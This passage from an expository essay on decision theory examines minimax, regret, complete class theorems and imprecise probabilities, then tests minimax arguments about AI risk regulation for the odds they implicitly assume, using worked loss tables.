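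Many statisticians instead choose a test by a convention, such as allowing at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the first distribution. Suppose both distributions are normal, the first with a mean of 0 and the second with a mean of 1, and each measurement has a variance of 1. The 5% convention then determines *c*.

| Number of measurements | Reject a mean of 0 when their average exceeds | Implied prior odds on a mean of 0 |
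|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 1 to 4.1 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 1 to 72 |

When a statistician plans 25 measurements instead of four, the implied odds shift heavily towards a mean of 1, because the statistician keeps one kind of error at 5% by convention while the extra data make the other kind rare. The statistician has not become almost certain that the mean is 1. Jerzy Neyman, who developed this approach to testing with Egon Pearson, called the adoption of a test "inductive behavior". The phrase fits here because the implied odds describe the statistician's behavior and are weak evidence of their opinion.

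### Savage's criticism of minimax

L. J. Savage reviewed Wald's work in 1951 and objected that minimax can be so pessimistic that someone following it ignores good evidence. The problem arises when some harm is unavoidable. Suppose again that a dangerous system adds 30 to the loss whatever the regulator does, and that using a perfect test adds 1.

| Plan | Loss if dangerous | Loss if safe | Worst case |
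|---|---|---|---|
| Delay without testing | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Test, then delay if dangerous and release if safe | 31 | 1 | 31 |

The minimax choice is to skip the test because testing slightly raises the worst-case loss, even though it would reduce the loss by 19 if the system is safe and add only 1 if the system is dangerous. The least favorable prior makes danger certain, and someone certain of danger would have no use for a test.

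Savage proposed applying minimax to regret instead, which here means subtracting the unavoidable 30 from the losses in the dangerous state. The regrets are then 0 and 20 for delay and 1 and 1 for testing, so the regulator tests. The objection doesn't affect Wald's example of two distributions, where a correct answer has no loss and the losses are already regrets. But it is a problem for anyone who treats the least favorable prior as a belief. In the earlier version without a test, the extra 30 raised that prior's probability of danger from 1/6 to 1. Using regrets brings it back to 1/6, though the facts and evidence are the same.

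In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage based statistics on personal probabilities. He still found a possible use for minimax in groups whose members agree about the losses but hold different priors. Such a group could choose the plan that minimizes the largest shortfall any member would find when judging by their own prior.

Suppose one of the regulator's advisers puts the probability of danger at 5% and another puts it at 50%. Delay has an average loss 14 higher than release under the first adviser's prior, and release has an average loss 40 higher than delay under the second's. If the regulator releases with probability 7/27, or about 26%, each adviser expects an average loss about 10.4 higher than that of the option they think best. Any lottery between release and delay minimizes average loss only if the probability of danger is 1/6. An outsider who treated the regulator's office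 as a single person would therefore infer that it believes the probability is 1/6, although nobody there does.

### The theorem as an argument for Bayesianism

On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, writers have used the theorem as a foundation for Bayesian decision theory. Abram Demski makes this case in *Complete Class* (2018), where he compares the theorem with two better-known arguments. A *Dutch book* argument shows that someone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A *money pump* argument shows that someone with circular preferences can be led to pay for each of a series of swaps that leaves them with what they had at the start.

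Demski finds both useful in practice but unsatisfying as foundations, because they justify constraints on real decisions by appealing to imaginary exploiters. He also denies that belief is the same thing as willingness to bet. The complete class theorem needs no exploiter and applies to the problem the person actually faces. If their plan matches no prior, someone can help them by pointing to a plan that dominates it. In a paper on what he called actualist rationality, the economist Charles Manski had dismissed the theorem as another bad argument. Demski agrees with much of that paper but thinks the theorem answers Manski's concerns.

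Suppose a fair coin decides whether the statistician will get four measurements or 16. Following the 5% convention at both sample sizes wrongly rejects a mean of 0 in 5% of cases and misses a mean of 1 in 18.5%. Setting *c* to about 2.1 for both sample sizes instead lowers the first error rate to just under 5% and the second to 15.0%. To get this improvement, the statistician has to use the same *c* for both sample sizes but needn't believe that the odds are 2.1 to 1.

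This is a good reason to plan as a Bayesian would, but it gives less help in choosing a prior. Demski says that the theorem supports only using "some" prior, and that realistic people have further reasons to prefer one that is spread out. This limitation is serious for a regulator. Suppose the regulator sincerely puts the probability of danger at 1% and delays anyway. Under that prior, the average loss is 19.8 from delaying and 1 from releasing. Yet delay is admissible, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, and an observer who inferred the regulator's belief from the choice would overestimate the probability the regulator gives to danger by a factor of at least 16.

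Demski also tries to remove the probabilities that the theorem assumes, since an argument for using probabilities should not begin with them. The usual setup specifies how likely each observation is in each state. He suggests describing the states more finely, so that each state also determines what the person will observe. The theorem still holds, but in the safety-test example it no longer rules anything out.

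In that example, doing the opposite of what the test indicated was inadmissible because the test detects 80% of dangerous systems. The finer description has four states.

| State | Loss from following the test | Loss from doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, alarm | 0 | 100 |
| Dangerous, no alarm | 100 | 0 |
| Safe, alarm | 20 | 0 |
| Safe, no alarm | 0 | 20 |

Neither rule now dominates the other. Doing the opposite is best under a prior in which alarms come only from safe systems and every system without an alarm is dangerous. Every rule is admissible, because changing the response to any observation improves the result in one state and worsens it in another. To rule out the foolish plan, we have to assume again that the test is fairly accurate, which is itself a probability judgment. How much the theorem rules out in practice therefore depends on how many probabilities the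 people using it already accept.

The proof also works if people replace the states, and Demski uses it to derive a version of the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about group decisions. Suppose release would cause a loss of 100 to one town and delay would cause a loss of 20 to another. A mayor who chooses a lottery between release and delay acts as if the first town has a weight of 1/6 and the second a weight of 5/6. These weights are derived in the same way as the regulator's prior, but they describe how much each town counts, not how likely anything is. Demski warns that sharing the same mathematics does not make the two kinds of weight the same.

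The weights can even change as probabilities do. Demski describes a result by Andrew Critch on groups whose members disagree about what they will observe. An efficient plan for such a group uses Bayes's formula to shift weight toward the members who predict better. If the first town had expected an alarm with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, an alarm would raise the first town's weight from 1/6 to 4/9. The towns' weights respond to evidence as beliefs should, but they are not beliefs about which town exists.

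### Beliefs without a single prior

Some critics accept that people should avoid dominated plans but deny that they need a single prior to do so. They often describe a person's belief using *imprecise probabilities*, meaning a set of priors instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* presents this approach as a way around some of the problems with precise probabilities. The philosopher James Joyce argues that it is the right response to incomplete evidence, because the spread of the set represents what the evidence leaves unsettled.

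Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend for the chance of rain and hearing "0.50496847". Most people would find the answer silly. Clifton concludes that they already reject unlimited precision, so we can set aside arguments against imprecision in principle and dispute only its extent. This is persuasive about what people believe, but less effective against a Bayesian who is talking about choices, because the regulator only needs to know which side of 1/6 the probability falls on to choose between release and delay.

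Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that Dutch books, complete class theorems and similar results show only that a person's behavior should look as if it came from some prior and utility function. These results do not require the person to write down probabilities or calculate averages. They also do not favor any particular prior, and the one that fits the choices afterward "might have nothing to do with the beliefs you consciously endorse". Kuzmics's finding about people who dislike unknown probabilities but choose as if they had a prior also supports this distinction between the prior that fits a person's choices and what the person believes.

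Clifton and DiGiovanni describe a person who has a set of priors and uses a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The rule identifies which plans the set permits, and the person then picks one, perhaps by minimax regret or by moral considerations such as how well each plan respects certain duties. The person avoids sure losses without adopting a single prior. Clifton and DiGiovanni allow that someone might still prefer ordinary Bayesianism because it is simpler, but they point out that the case for it then rests on simplicity rather than dominance.

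A set of priors can support a definite recommendation. If the regulator's probabilities of danger range from 5% to 40%, they don't settle whether to release or delay, since release is better at the low end and delay at the high end. But once the safety test is available, following it is better than either at every probability in the range. At 5%, following the test has an average loss of 4.8, compared with 5 for release and 19 for delay. At 40%, its average loss is 10.4, compared with 40 for release and 12 for delay. A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* argued similarly that uncertainty about every single action need not leave every plan equally permissible.

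In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga defends precise probabilities with a pair of bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, while the second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. Rejecting the first is best on average only if the claim has a probability of at least 60%, and rejecting the second only if it has a probability of at most 40%. A person whose set of priors runs from 30% to 70% could defend rejecting either bet alone, but would give up a certain $5 by rejecting both.

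Judging whole plans avoids the loss, because accepting both bets dominates rejecting both. But someone who has turned down the first bet must then accept the second, even though their opinion of the claim has not changed. In the comments on *Winning isn't enough*, a reader asked whether a person who recalculates the permissible plans at every step would get into trouble. The reply was that they probably would, unless they also ruled out plans that looked dominated from some fixed earlier point of view. Clifton and DiGiovanni mention a view that rejects this demand altogether, Brian Hedden's *time-slice* view, on which a person has no duty to carry out plans they made at an earlier time. A person who follows that view is free to recalculate but is no longer protected against the loss.

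### An objection to choosing any prior you like

If a set of priors does not settle a choice, a Bayesian can suggest picking one prior from the set. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, treats this as a serious challenge because, even if the pick is arbitrary, it is not obvious what is wrong with that. His answer uses a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods.

Blaise can follow one of *m* faiths or live a secular life. If a god exists, a secular life is worth −10, following that god's faith is worth 9, and following any other is worth −11. If there is no god, a secular life is worth 0 and a religious one is worth −1. Following a faith is therefore better on average than a secular life only if its god has a probability of more than 5%.

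Blaise has the same evidence about every god and considers any logically possible prior reasonable. He could pick a prior that gives one god a 5% probability and follow that faith. Nehring argues that he would be deceiving himself, because he has no more reason to favor that god than any other, and if there are more than 20 gods, they can't all have a 5% probability. Choosing at random among 25 faiths is worth −10.2 on average if a god exists and −1 if none does. A secular life is better either way, and Nehring concludes that Blaise should live one.

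This example is a problem for both sides. Blaise's set includes the prior that supports one faith, so a choice is not justified just because it is supported by a prior the person considers reasonable. But Nehring, who does not think a rational person must have a single prior, still criticizes Blaise for acting as if he gave one god a probability of 5%. The implied odds can count against a choice even when nobody believes them, because defending the choice by its average outcome would require reasons for those odds.

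Nehring also doubts that we can infer people's thoughts from *representation theorems*, which show that choices obeying certain rules fit a particular formula. In his view, such a theorem describes behavior compactly but doesn't explain it, because no formal argument leads from choices alone to the thoughts behind them. He notes that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend using these formulas to suggest motives. His criticism also applies to sets of priors. A regulator who delays may fit a model with many priors, but that doesn't show that the regulator has them in mind.

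### Whether bets would reveal the prior

In the comments on *Winning isn't enough*, a reader and a defender of the essay disagreed about whether the prior that fits a person's choices must belong to the set of priors they consider reasonable. The reader thought that it should. The defender answered that the prior is "nothing more than a mathematical device for representing some structure of behavior". The reader replied that somebody might offer a bet on any question, so to avoid a dominated plan, the person must decide in advance what odds to accept, and those odds have to agree with the prior that fits their other choices. The reader added that the person should bet only at odds within their set, and concluded that the prior must be in the set too. When the defender asked why the person should bet at the odds given by that prior, the reader answered that someone who bet at other odds could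 not be described as maximizing expected value under it.

We can test the argument on a regulator who thinks the probability of danger is between 1% and 5% but delays on minimax grounds. Suppose an insurer offers a contract that costs 15 and pays 150 if the system is dangerous, in the same units as the losses. Even at 5%, the expected payment is 7.5, less than the price, so the regulator refuses it.

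| Plan | Loss if dangerous | Loss if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Delay and refuse the contract | 0 | 20 |
| Release and buy the contract | −35 | 15 |

The second plan is better in both states. Delaying is justified only if the probability is at least 1/6, and refusing the contract only if it is at most 1/10, so no single prior supports both choices.

The reader was right that the bets do not have to be likely, if the regulator can randomize. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will offer a contract that costs 10 and pays 100 if the system is dangerous. If the regulator plans to accept it and releases the system with probability 0.7%, the expected loss is −0.2 if the system is dangerous and 19.96 if it is safe. In both states this is slightly better than delaying the system and refusing the contract.

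The argument shows that the regulator must change something, but not what. The regulator could release the system, in line with the band of 1% to 5%, or keep delaying and buy the contract, which looks like a bad deal at every probability in that band. The second plan is consistent with a prior of 1/6, and no other plan dominates it. To rule it out, we must also assume that people should bet only at odds within their set of probabilities, and the complete class theorem does not imply this.

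However, the reader's conclusion follows even without bets for someone who judges every plan by their set of priors. Suppose the band runs from 10% to 30%, and the regulator rejects a plan if some alternative has a lower average loss at every probability in the band. A plan's average loss is linear in the probability, so comparing plans at the two ends is enough.

| Act | Average loss at 10% | Average loss at 30% |
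|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 30 |
| Delay | 18 | 14 |

The separating-line argument also applies if we treat the two ends of the band as states. If lotteries are available, any plan that survives is best under some weighting of the two ends. For example, a lottery between release and delay is best only under weights of 2/3 on 10% and 1/3 on 30%, which average to a probability of 1/6, inside the band. So if the regulator respects the band throughout, at least one supporting prior lies within it. But the regulator need not think that 1/6 describes the danger better than 15% or 20%.

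All of this assumes that an insurer's payment can make up for the harm. A payment can offset the sales lost to a needless delay, but it may do little to make up for a disaster that kills many people. If no bets pay in the same units as the losses, the regulator's opinion about the odds of danger can differ from the odds implied by its choice to delay, and its plan need not be dominated.

### What each side must concede

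The Bayesian has to concede that a supporting prior is evidence of a mental state only if there is some reason to think the person was minimizing average loss. A minimax regulator's least favorable prior differs from a belief because it responds to the losses and not to the evidence. If the loss from needless delay doubled, the least favorable probability of danger would rise from 1/6 to 2/7, even though nobody had learned anything about the system. If a hundred similar systems then proved safe, the regulator would probably think danger less likely, but the least favorable probability would stay at 2/7. As earlier examples showed, it also changes when the regulator plans a test or combines two decisions.

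The critic has to concede that a regulator cannot defend a dominated plan by saying "we made no assumption about the odds." When lotteries are available and there are finitely many states, a plan that is not optimal under any prior is worse than some other plan whatever the regulator believes. The critic can still use a set of priors, or none, but has to compare whole plans and then keep to the one selected.

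Whether someone would bet at the implicit odds depends on the person and on the bets available. A regulator who delayed under minimax might refuse a contract that a Bayesian with a prior of 1/6 would buy. If the regulator made both decisions as a single plan, both choices would fit one prior, though adding the contract to the problem could make that prior something other than 1/6. An observer can't tell from the decision to delay alone whether the regulator would take the bet, but can find out by offering the contract or asking about it.

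## Testing a minimax argument about AI risk for implicit odds

The regulator in the earlier examples had a complete loss table. AI policy proposals rarely include one, and several that sound like minimax recommend a different rule. To look for implicit odds in a proposal, an analyst has to establish which rule it recommends and then assume values for the missing losses.

### Proposals that use a worst-case rule

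Tokson recommends maximin by name and calls AI a prime example of where to use it. He concludes that meaningful regulation is better than leaving the industry alone or waiting for more evidence. He also supports SB 1047, a California bill that aimed to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He does not list states or assign losses.

Tokson does require that the technology create a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Strict maximin has no such condition, since it treats a one-in-a-billion disaster like a probable one. Calling the risk nontrivial is already a rough statement about its probability. Tokson supports that judgment with a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave human extinction or something equivalent a probability of at least 10%.

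Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, is far more skeptical of the rule but allows a similar exception. He calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating them anyway.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a regulator supervising a developer who learns about a new technology as work proceeds. The regulator does not know how that learning will go. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a fixed tax combined with a hard quota on development. In the worst case, the developer becomes just optimistic enough to keep going, and the quota limits the damage. The regulator assumes the worst only about the developer's learning. The regulator's odds that the technology is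 dangerous are an input to the model, and the regulator should change the quota when those odds change.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a different method, *Robust Decision Making*. Analysts test each candidate strategy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for those in which it fails. They do not need to agree on how likely the futures are. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on LessWrong, would apply the method to tens of thousands of computer-generated scenarios, though its author knew of nobody doing this yet for AI governance. The proposal gives an example from the board game Othello, in which a player tests a strategy on billions of games, finds that it does badly in the endgame, and plans to switch strategies then.

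Robust Decision Making leaves people to decide how to weigh a strategy that fails slightly in many futures against one that fails badly in a few, so it isn't minimax. It implies no odds until they decide. If an analyst picks the strategy that does acceptably in the most scenarios, that choice is a Bayes rule under a prior that gives every scenario equal weight. Suppose delay does acceptably in 700 of 1,000 scenarios and release in 600, so the analyst chooses delay. If a programmer then adds 200 variants of a blockade of Taiwan in which only release does well, release leads by 800 to 700. The added scenarios change the implied odds even though nobody has learned anything about Taiwan.

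Other writing on AI comes close to minimax without adopting it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers whether the precautionary principle in international law requires states to regulate AI even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends early regulation that governments can scale up and quickly revise. Despite a title that suggests maximin, RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) advises security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. Attributing a least favorable prior to any of these works would mean testing a rule that its writers did not propose.

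### Tokson's argument with numbers added

Tokson compares three acts: imposing safety requirements now, leaving the industry alone, and waiting to see. All the numbers below are assumptions. The two states are a dangerous world and a harmless one. In the dangerous world, catastrophe has a 10% probability without the requirements and 8% with them. A catastrophe is a loss of 100, and imposing the requirements is a loss of 1. Waiting means imposing the same requirements after a warning, which has a 50% chance of arriving in time if the world is dangerous and never arrives if it is harmless.

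| Act | Risk in the dangerous world | Risk in the harmless world |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the industry alone | 10 | 0 |
| Wait and see | 9.5 | 0 |
| Impose requirements now | 9 | 1 |

Waiting dominates leaving the industry alone, so the choice is between waiting and acting now. Acting now has the lowest worst-case risk, and lotteries do not change this, since any chance of waiting would raise the risk in the dangerous world. The least favorable prior assigns probability 1 to the dangerous world. Someone can prefer acting now without holding that prior, because many other priors also support it. How many depends on the loss from a catastrophe.

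| Assumed loss from a catastrophe | Lowest probability of a dangerous world at which acting now beats leaving the industry alone | Lowest probability at which it also beats waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Under these assumptions, catastrophe has a probability of 10% in a dangerous world and zero otherwise, so the 10% that Tokson takes from the survey would mean that the world is certainly dangerous. Someone who accepted that figure would favor the requirements in every row by comparing average losses, without needing maximin.

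The result depends much more on how well the requirements work. If a catastrophe were a loss of 100 and the requirements reduced its probability in the dangerous world only from 10% to 9.9%, their risk there would be 10.9. That is higher than the risk of leaving the industry alone, so no regulation would be the maximin choice. If the loss were infinite, all three acts would have infinite risk in the dangerous world and would tie under maximin.

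### The argument that estimates cannot guide policy

Tokson was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reject the estimates because there are no similar past events or suitable theory to base them on. They also object on political grounds, arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's intuition is not one. They do not object when companies or academics use such forecasts.

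Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for the missing explanation when the events being forecast are rare. They imagine two forecasters. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except that it never reports less than 1%. For the first to have a 95% chance of the better score, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it.

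The problem with track records is more serious when the possible catastrophe is worse, because the choice then depends more on probabilities that nobody can check. In the table above, if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, acting now requires a 67% probability of a dangerous world, and a forecaster's habit of rounding up tiny probabilities makes no difference at that level. If the loss is 10,000, the required probability is about 1%, and no realistic track record could distinguish a sound estimate from one that is far too high.

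Tokson replies that forecasters can split the event into parts that have precedents. They can ask whether researchers will build AI that surpasses people, whether it will fail to share human goals, and whether a more capable species tends to wipe out a less capable one, then multiply the probabilities. If the three figures are 50%, 40% and 50%, the product is 10%. If each figure is twice as high as it should be, the correct product is 1.25%. The precedents make the estimate easier to discuss, but it remains very uncertain.

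Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stated probabilities let people see who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this for milestones such as test results and economic effects. The dispute is about catastrophes, for which nobody can build a track record.

Phillips-Robins had already argued the opposite for US agencies in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022). He applies Friedman's argument to officials, who, like a person at a crosswalk, cannot avoid choosing. He therefore wants agencies to calculate costs and benefits for catastrophic risks. He would also require a written justification, because he distrusts results that depend on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. But having to choose does not mean that officials can estimate the odds well.

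Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim about probability themselves when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. The reader who pointed out that uncertainty applies in both directions asked how they could be confident of this if the forecasts are so unreliable. They could answer that it is easier to judge whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than to estimate the risk. Even so, neither the regulator's original table nor the one for Tokson's argument includes a state in which restrictions cause a catastrophe.

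### When the choice changes the chance of catastrophe

Another reader of the essay asked what a probability of AI catastrophe assumes about human action. For an asteroid, one can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes and then ask how much a defense would reduce it. For AI, there is no risk unless people build the systems, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them. The reader saw no baseline for measuring the effect of a policy and concluded that the probabilistic approach was useless.

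The basic theory has the same difficulty because it assumes that the choice does not affect the state. The assumption holds again if each state is redefined to specify both what would happen if the regulator released the system and what would happen if the regulator delayed it. The regulator's choice then determines which of the two happens but does not change the state. In the next table, a catastrophe carries a loss of 100, and delay adds 20 to the loss in every state.

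| State | Loss from release | Loss from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe either way | 100 | 120 |
| Catastrophe only if released | 100 | 20 |
| Catastrophe only if delayed | 0 | 120 |
| No catastrophe either way | 0 | 20 |

Neither act dominates the other. The average loss from release is 100 times the probability of catastrophe if released. The average loss from delay is 100 times the probability of catastrophe if delayed, plus 20. Delay is therefore at least as good when

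probability of catastrophe if released − probability of catastrophe if delayed ≥ 20/100.

Someone who minimizes average loss and prefers delay must think delay cuts the probability of catastrophe by at least 20 percentage points. A high total risk is not enough to support this claim. Suppose one regulator puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% with release and 85% with delay. Release is then better, with an average loss of 90 against 105 for delay. A second regulator, who is much less worried about AI, puts the probabilities at 25% and 2%. Delay is better in this case, because its average loss is 22 and that of release is 25.

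A forecast of total risk can still rule out some choices, because delay cannot remove more risk than exists. The table below uses estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 from the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. For illustration, it treats each estimate as the probability of catastrophe given release. The loss from delay stays at 20.

| Estimate | Smallest catastrophe loss at which delay is best, if it removes all the risk | The same, if it removes a tenth of the risk |
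|---|---|---|
| 12% (upper quartile of AI experts) | 167 | 1,667 |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 667 | 6,667 |
| 1% (upper quartile of forecasting specialists) | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.25% (lower quartile of AI experts) | 8,000 | 80,000 |

The choice of column matters as much as a large disagreement between forecasters, and the tournament's estimates don't show which one a regulator should use. Delay might even raise the risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the short run. They reason that society spends less time at each level of technology and becomes richer sooner, which makes it more willing to pay for safety. They make exceptions, including for sufficiently extreme policy failures. If delay does raise the probability of catastrophe,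 as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions do, release has the lower average loss however bad a catastrophe would be.

In the paired problem, minimax favors release, because the worst-case loss is 100 for release and 120 for delay. Randomizing between the two does not help, since any chance of delay raises the expected loss above 100 when catastrophe would follow either act. The lowest worst-case risk is therefore 100, and a prior has a Bayes risk that high only if both acts lose at least 100 on average. The least favorable priors therefore make catastrophe certain with release and at least 80% likely with delay. A regulator who is that pessimistic releases the system because delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe too little to justify the loss it adds.

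Savage's objection applies here, because the worst case includes harm that the regulator cannot prevent. Minimax still favors release even if the catastrophe loses a million, because the worst cases are then 1,000,000 for release and 1,000,020 for delay. But a small change in how delay affects a catastrophe that happens anyway can reverse the answer. If a catastrophe after a delay loses only 95 in total, because people live more years before it, then the worst case for delay is 95 and minimax favors delay.

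This is a problem for Tokson's argument, which requires only that regulation reduce a catastrophic risk, so a catastrophe may still happen under regulation. If each state specifies what happens under each policy, the worst case for regulation is a catastrophe plus the cost of the requirements, and maximin favors leaving the industry unregulated. Maximin favored regulation in the earlier table because the states had probabilities of 10% and 8% built in. To recommend regulation, a maximin regulator has to rely on such probabilities or assume that regulation makes the worst outcome less severe or rules it out. Phillips-Robins says that the precautionary principle is indeterminate for extreme risks, and maximin has a similar problem when a catastrophe is possible under every policy.

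### Policies meant to help in every state

Some proposals try to avoid the tradeoff. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulation for now but build the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary. It describes such proposals as win-win policies that reduce risk "without meaningfully impacting innovation". If such a policy has no drawbacks and sometimes prevents a catastrophe, it dominates doing nothing. It is then at least as good as doing nothing under every prior, so we can't infer any odds from the choice.

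If the policy itself causes a small loss, the choice does have implied odds. Suppose that loss is 0.5 and the loss from catastrophe is 100. To be worth adopting, the policy must reduce the probability of catastrophe by at least half a percentage point. If the loss from catastrophe is 10,000, the required reduction is only 0.005 percentage points. A critic could also add a state in which a future government uses its new capacity to impose a harmful rule. The policy would then no longer dominate doing nothing, and its defenders would have to argue that this state is unlikely.

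Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. In a later paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend making society more resilient and treating the reduction of uncertainty as a major policy goal. They also warn that drastic interventions could make things much worse.

Suppose a resilience policy has side benefits worth 5. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, the policy is best on average unless it raises the probability of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. If the loss would be 10,000, the limit is 0.05 percentage points. So a policy that helps when the risk is negligible could do harm on balance if it makes a very large catastrophe slightly more likely. To show that it helps at every level of risk, its supporters also need to argue that it does not raise the risk.

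### States that nobody has listed

All these calculations assume a complete list of states. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that decision theory requires this list in advance and so applies only to "known unknowns". They are discussing missing data in research rather than AI regulation, but the requirement is the same. Sunstein, in the section of his article on Knight headed *‘We simply do not know’*, similarly separates Knightian uncertainty from ignorance, where people do not even know what kinds of harm they face.

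Adding one state can reverse a minimax regulator's decision. The next table uses the losses from the paired problem without lotteries, and also applies minimax to regret. Release has a regret of 80 if it alone causes a catastrophe. Delay has a regret of 120 if it alone causes one, and 20 if the outcome is the same either way.

| States on the list | Minimax loss | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe only if released; no catastrophe | Delay | Delay |
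| The same two, plus catastrophe either way | Release | Delay |
| The first two, plus catastrophe only if delayed | Release | Release |
| All four | Release | Release |

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. They disagree in the second row here because a catastrophe that happens either way raises the worst-case loss from delay to 120 but adds only 20 to the regret.

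Neither rule depends on how plausible the new state is, so both favor release once an analyst adds even a far-fetched story in which delay causes a catastrophe. At these losses, a state with a probability of one in a million makes almost no difference to someone who minimizes average loss. But that person needs a reason to consider the story so unlikely, and the complete class theorem provides no way to assign probabilities to new states.

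When lotteries are allowed and all four states are on the list, minimax regret gives a less abrupt answer, which is to release with probability 60%. The expected regret is then 48 both when only release causes a catastrophe and when only delay does. The least favorable prior puts 60% on the first of these states and 40% on the second, so someone who held it would be certain that exactly one of the two choices leads to catastrophe. The 20-percentage-point difference between the two probabilities again comes from the cost of delay, not from evidence.

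Adding a catch-all state for everything nobody has thought of does not solve the problem. If both acts lose 150 in that state, their worst cases are equal, so minimax loss ranks them equally. The comparison by minimax regret does not change, nor does the comparison by average loss if the relative odds of the other states stay the same. But there are no grounds for saying that both acts lose the same amount in a state whose contents are unknown. Generating thousands of scenarios by computer makes the list longer and may turn up surprising combinations, but the program can vary only the factors someone has included.

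### Losses that do not share a scale

The implied risk reduction is the cost of delay divided by the loss from a catastrophe. A regulator may refuse to measure lives, economic growth and political freedom on one scale. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the costs of restrictions can fall more heavily on some groups, such as people and companies that benefit from open AI models.

Without lotteries, minimax needs only a ranking of outcomes, not a common scale. Suppose people agree that delay is worse than no delay, that a catastrophe is worse than a needless delay, and that a catastrophe after a delay is worst of all. Release is then the minimax act in the four-state problem, whatever the numbers are. Needing only a ranking is an advantage over rules that average losses, but a ranking is not enough to calculate the implied odds. The required risk reduction could be almost zero or almost 100 percentage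 points, depending on an exchange rate that the regulator has not given.

Anyone who chooses delay by comparing average results on both scales must still think that delay reduces the probability of catastrophe by some amount. Otherwise, release would be at least as good for safety and would avoid the downside of delay.

A rough range of exchange rates may be enough to settle the choice. If the regulator is confident that a catastrophe is between five and 500 times as bad as a delay, the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay is between 0.2 and 20 percentage points. A delay that cuts the risk by 30 points is then justified at every exchange rate in the range, and one that cuts it by 0.1 points is justified at none. People will be unable even to rank some outcomes. For example, they may be unable to say whether a disaster that kills a million people is worse than permanent emergency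 rule, in which case minimax has no agreed worst case to minimize.

### Several governments and companies choosing separately

Mengesha points out that no single organization controls the response to AI risk. A company that invests in safety bears the cost while others share the benefit, so each company is tempted to leave the investment to the others.

Suppose two companies have similar systems, which are either both dangerous or both safe. If they are dangerous, a release by either company causes a catastrophe, with an assumed loss of 100 to each company. Delay is again assumed to bring a company a loss of 20 in either state. If the systems are dangerous, the losses to one company are as follows.

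| The company's choice | Other company delays | Other company releases |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 20 | 120 |
| Release | 100 | 100 |

If the systems are safe, delay loses 20 and release loses nothing, whatever the other company does. A company that treats the other's choice as part of the unknown state has a worst-case loss of 120 from delay and 100 from release. Under minimax, both companies therefore release, and each loses 100 if the systems are dangerous. If the companies decided together, they would delay under minimax, because each would then lose at most 20. Applying minimax separately raises each company's worst-case loss from 20 to 100.

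Separate choices also make it harder to infer what a company thinks. If neither company's choice affects the other's, delay by one prevents a catastrophe only when the systems are dangerous and the other company also delays. Delay is best on average when

probability of danger × probability that the other company delays ≥ 20/100.

A company that puts the probability of danger at 90% but gives its rival a 20% chance of delaying expects its own delay to cut the risk by 18 percentage points. That is less than the 20 points needed to justify delay, so it releases. An observer who ignored the rival would wrongly conclude that the company put the probability of danger below 20%. More rivals make the problem worse. If there are five, each independently 90% likely to delay, the chance that all five do is 59%, and delay is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is at least 34%.

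Mengesha cites experiments based on climate policy in which groups had to contribute enough money to prevent a catastrophe. When players were uncertain about how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes. As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and companies, governments and infrastructure operators would file plans for what they would do in each one and what would trigger the response. They could file these plans without agreeing on probabilities.

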